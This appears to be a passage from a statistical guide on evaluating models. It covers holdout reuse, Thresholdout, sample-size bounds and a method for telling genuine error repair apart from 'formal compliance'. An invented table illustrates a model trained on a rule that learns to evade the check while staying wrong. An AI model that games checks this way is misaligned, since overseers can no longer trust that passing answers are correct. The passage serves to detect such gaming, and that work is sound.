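Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, because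 they had used that set to choose the attributes.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. If the training and holdout results are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a mechanism that reveals even less because it answers only yes or no.

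The cost of reuse can also be expressed as a number of test cases. For a model chosen without looking at the test, Dwork and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability that an average over *n* cases is off by *τ* or more:

2e^(−2τ²n).

A developer needs 738 cases to keep the probability of an error of five percentage points or more below 5%. If she chooses the best of 20 candidates in each of ten rounds, starting each round from the previous winner, there are 20¹⁰ possible final models. She then needs 6,729 cases to have the same guarantee for all of them. This assumes that only the identity of each winner affects the next round. If she also studies which cases failed, she needs more.

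Choosing a model by a rule can favour formal compliance over accuracy, and neither fresh cases nor Thresholdout prevents this. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of questions and the rule catches half of its errors, while another is wrong on 25% and the rule catches 30% of them. Their violation rates are 10% and 7.5%, so a developer who chooses by violation rate picks the less accurate model. Testing on more new cases would not help, because the second model really does break the rule less often. A developer who has used a rule to choose a model therefore needs a different rule for the final test.

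### Separating repair from formal compliance

Labelled questions can show what happened to each error. A developer can measure this in four steps:

1. Set aside questions with known answers that play no part in training or in choosing models.
2. Before training, record whether each of the model's answers is correct, wrong and flagged by the rule, or wrong and accepted.
3. Train two copies of the model in the same way, except that only one is trained on the rule.
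4. Put the same questions to both copies and record the results in the same way.

The invented results below are for the copy trained on the rule. They start from the same 1,000 answers as the earlier example.

| Before training | Correct after | Wrong and accepted after | Wrong and flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 782 | 16 | 2 | 800 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 57 | 3 | 80 |
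| Wrong and flagged | 60 | 45 | 15 | 120 |
| **Total** | 862 | 118 | 20 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 violations before training, 105 disappeared, 60 through repair and 45 through formal compliance. The model improved, with wrong answers falling from 200 to 138. But the check's detection rate fell from 60% to 14%, and the error rate among answers that passed the check rose from 9.1% to 12.0%.

The copy trained without the rule shows how many violations would have disappeared anyway, through ordinary learning or random variation between answers. If 30 of its 120 flagged answers also became correct, the rule accounts for only about 30 of the 60 repairs. For rules that link several answers, the developer can count each group as one case and call it wrong if any answer in it is wrong. Probability forecasts are rarely simply right or wrong, so for those she can compare Brier scores on resolved questions.

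### How many passing answers to label

If labels are expensive, a developer can estimate the error rate after a pass by labelling only a random sample of passing answers. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *m*, the sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m²,

where *q* is a rough guess at the error rate. With *q* at 10% and *m* at three percentage points, she needs 385 labels. A margin of two points takes 865. The formula works poorly when errors are very rare, but if a sample of 300 contains none, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

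The sample must come from the final model and from the kind of questions it will be asked. If she uses the labels to correct the model, as in audit correction, she will need a new sample for the next estimate.

Comparing error rates before and after training takes more labels when the change is small. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9.1% to 12.0% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,700 labelled passes from each model. Detecting a rise from 9.1% to 18.4%, which pure formal compliance produced in the first example, requires only about 210 from each.
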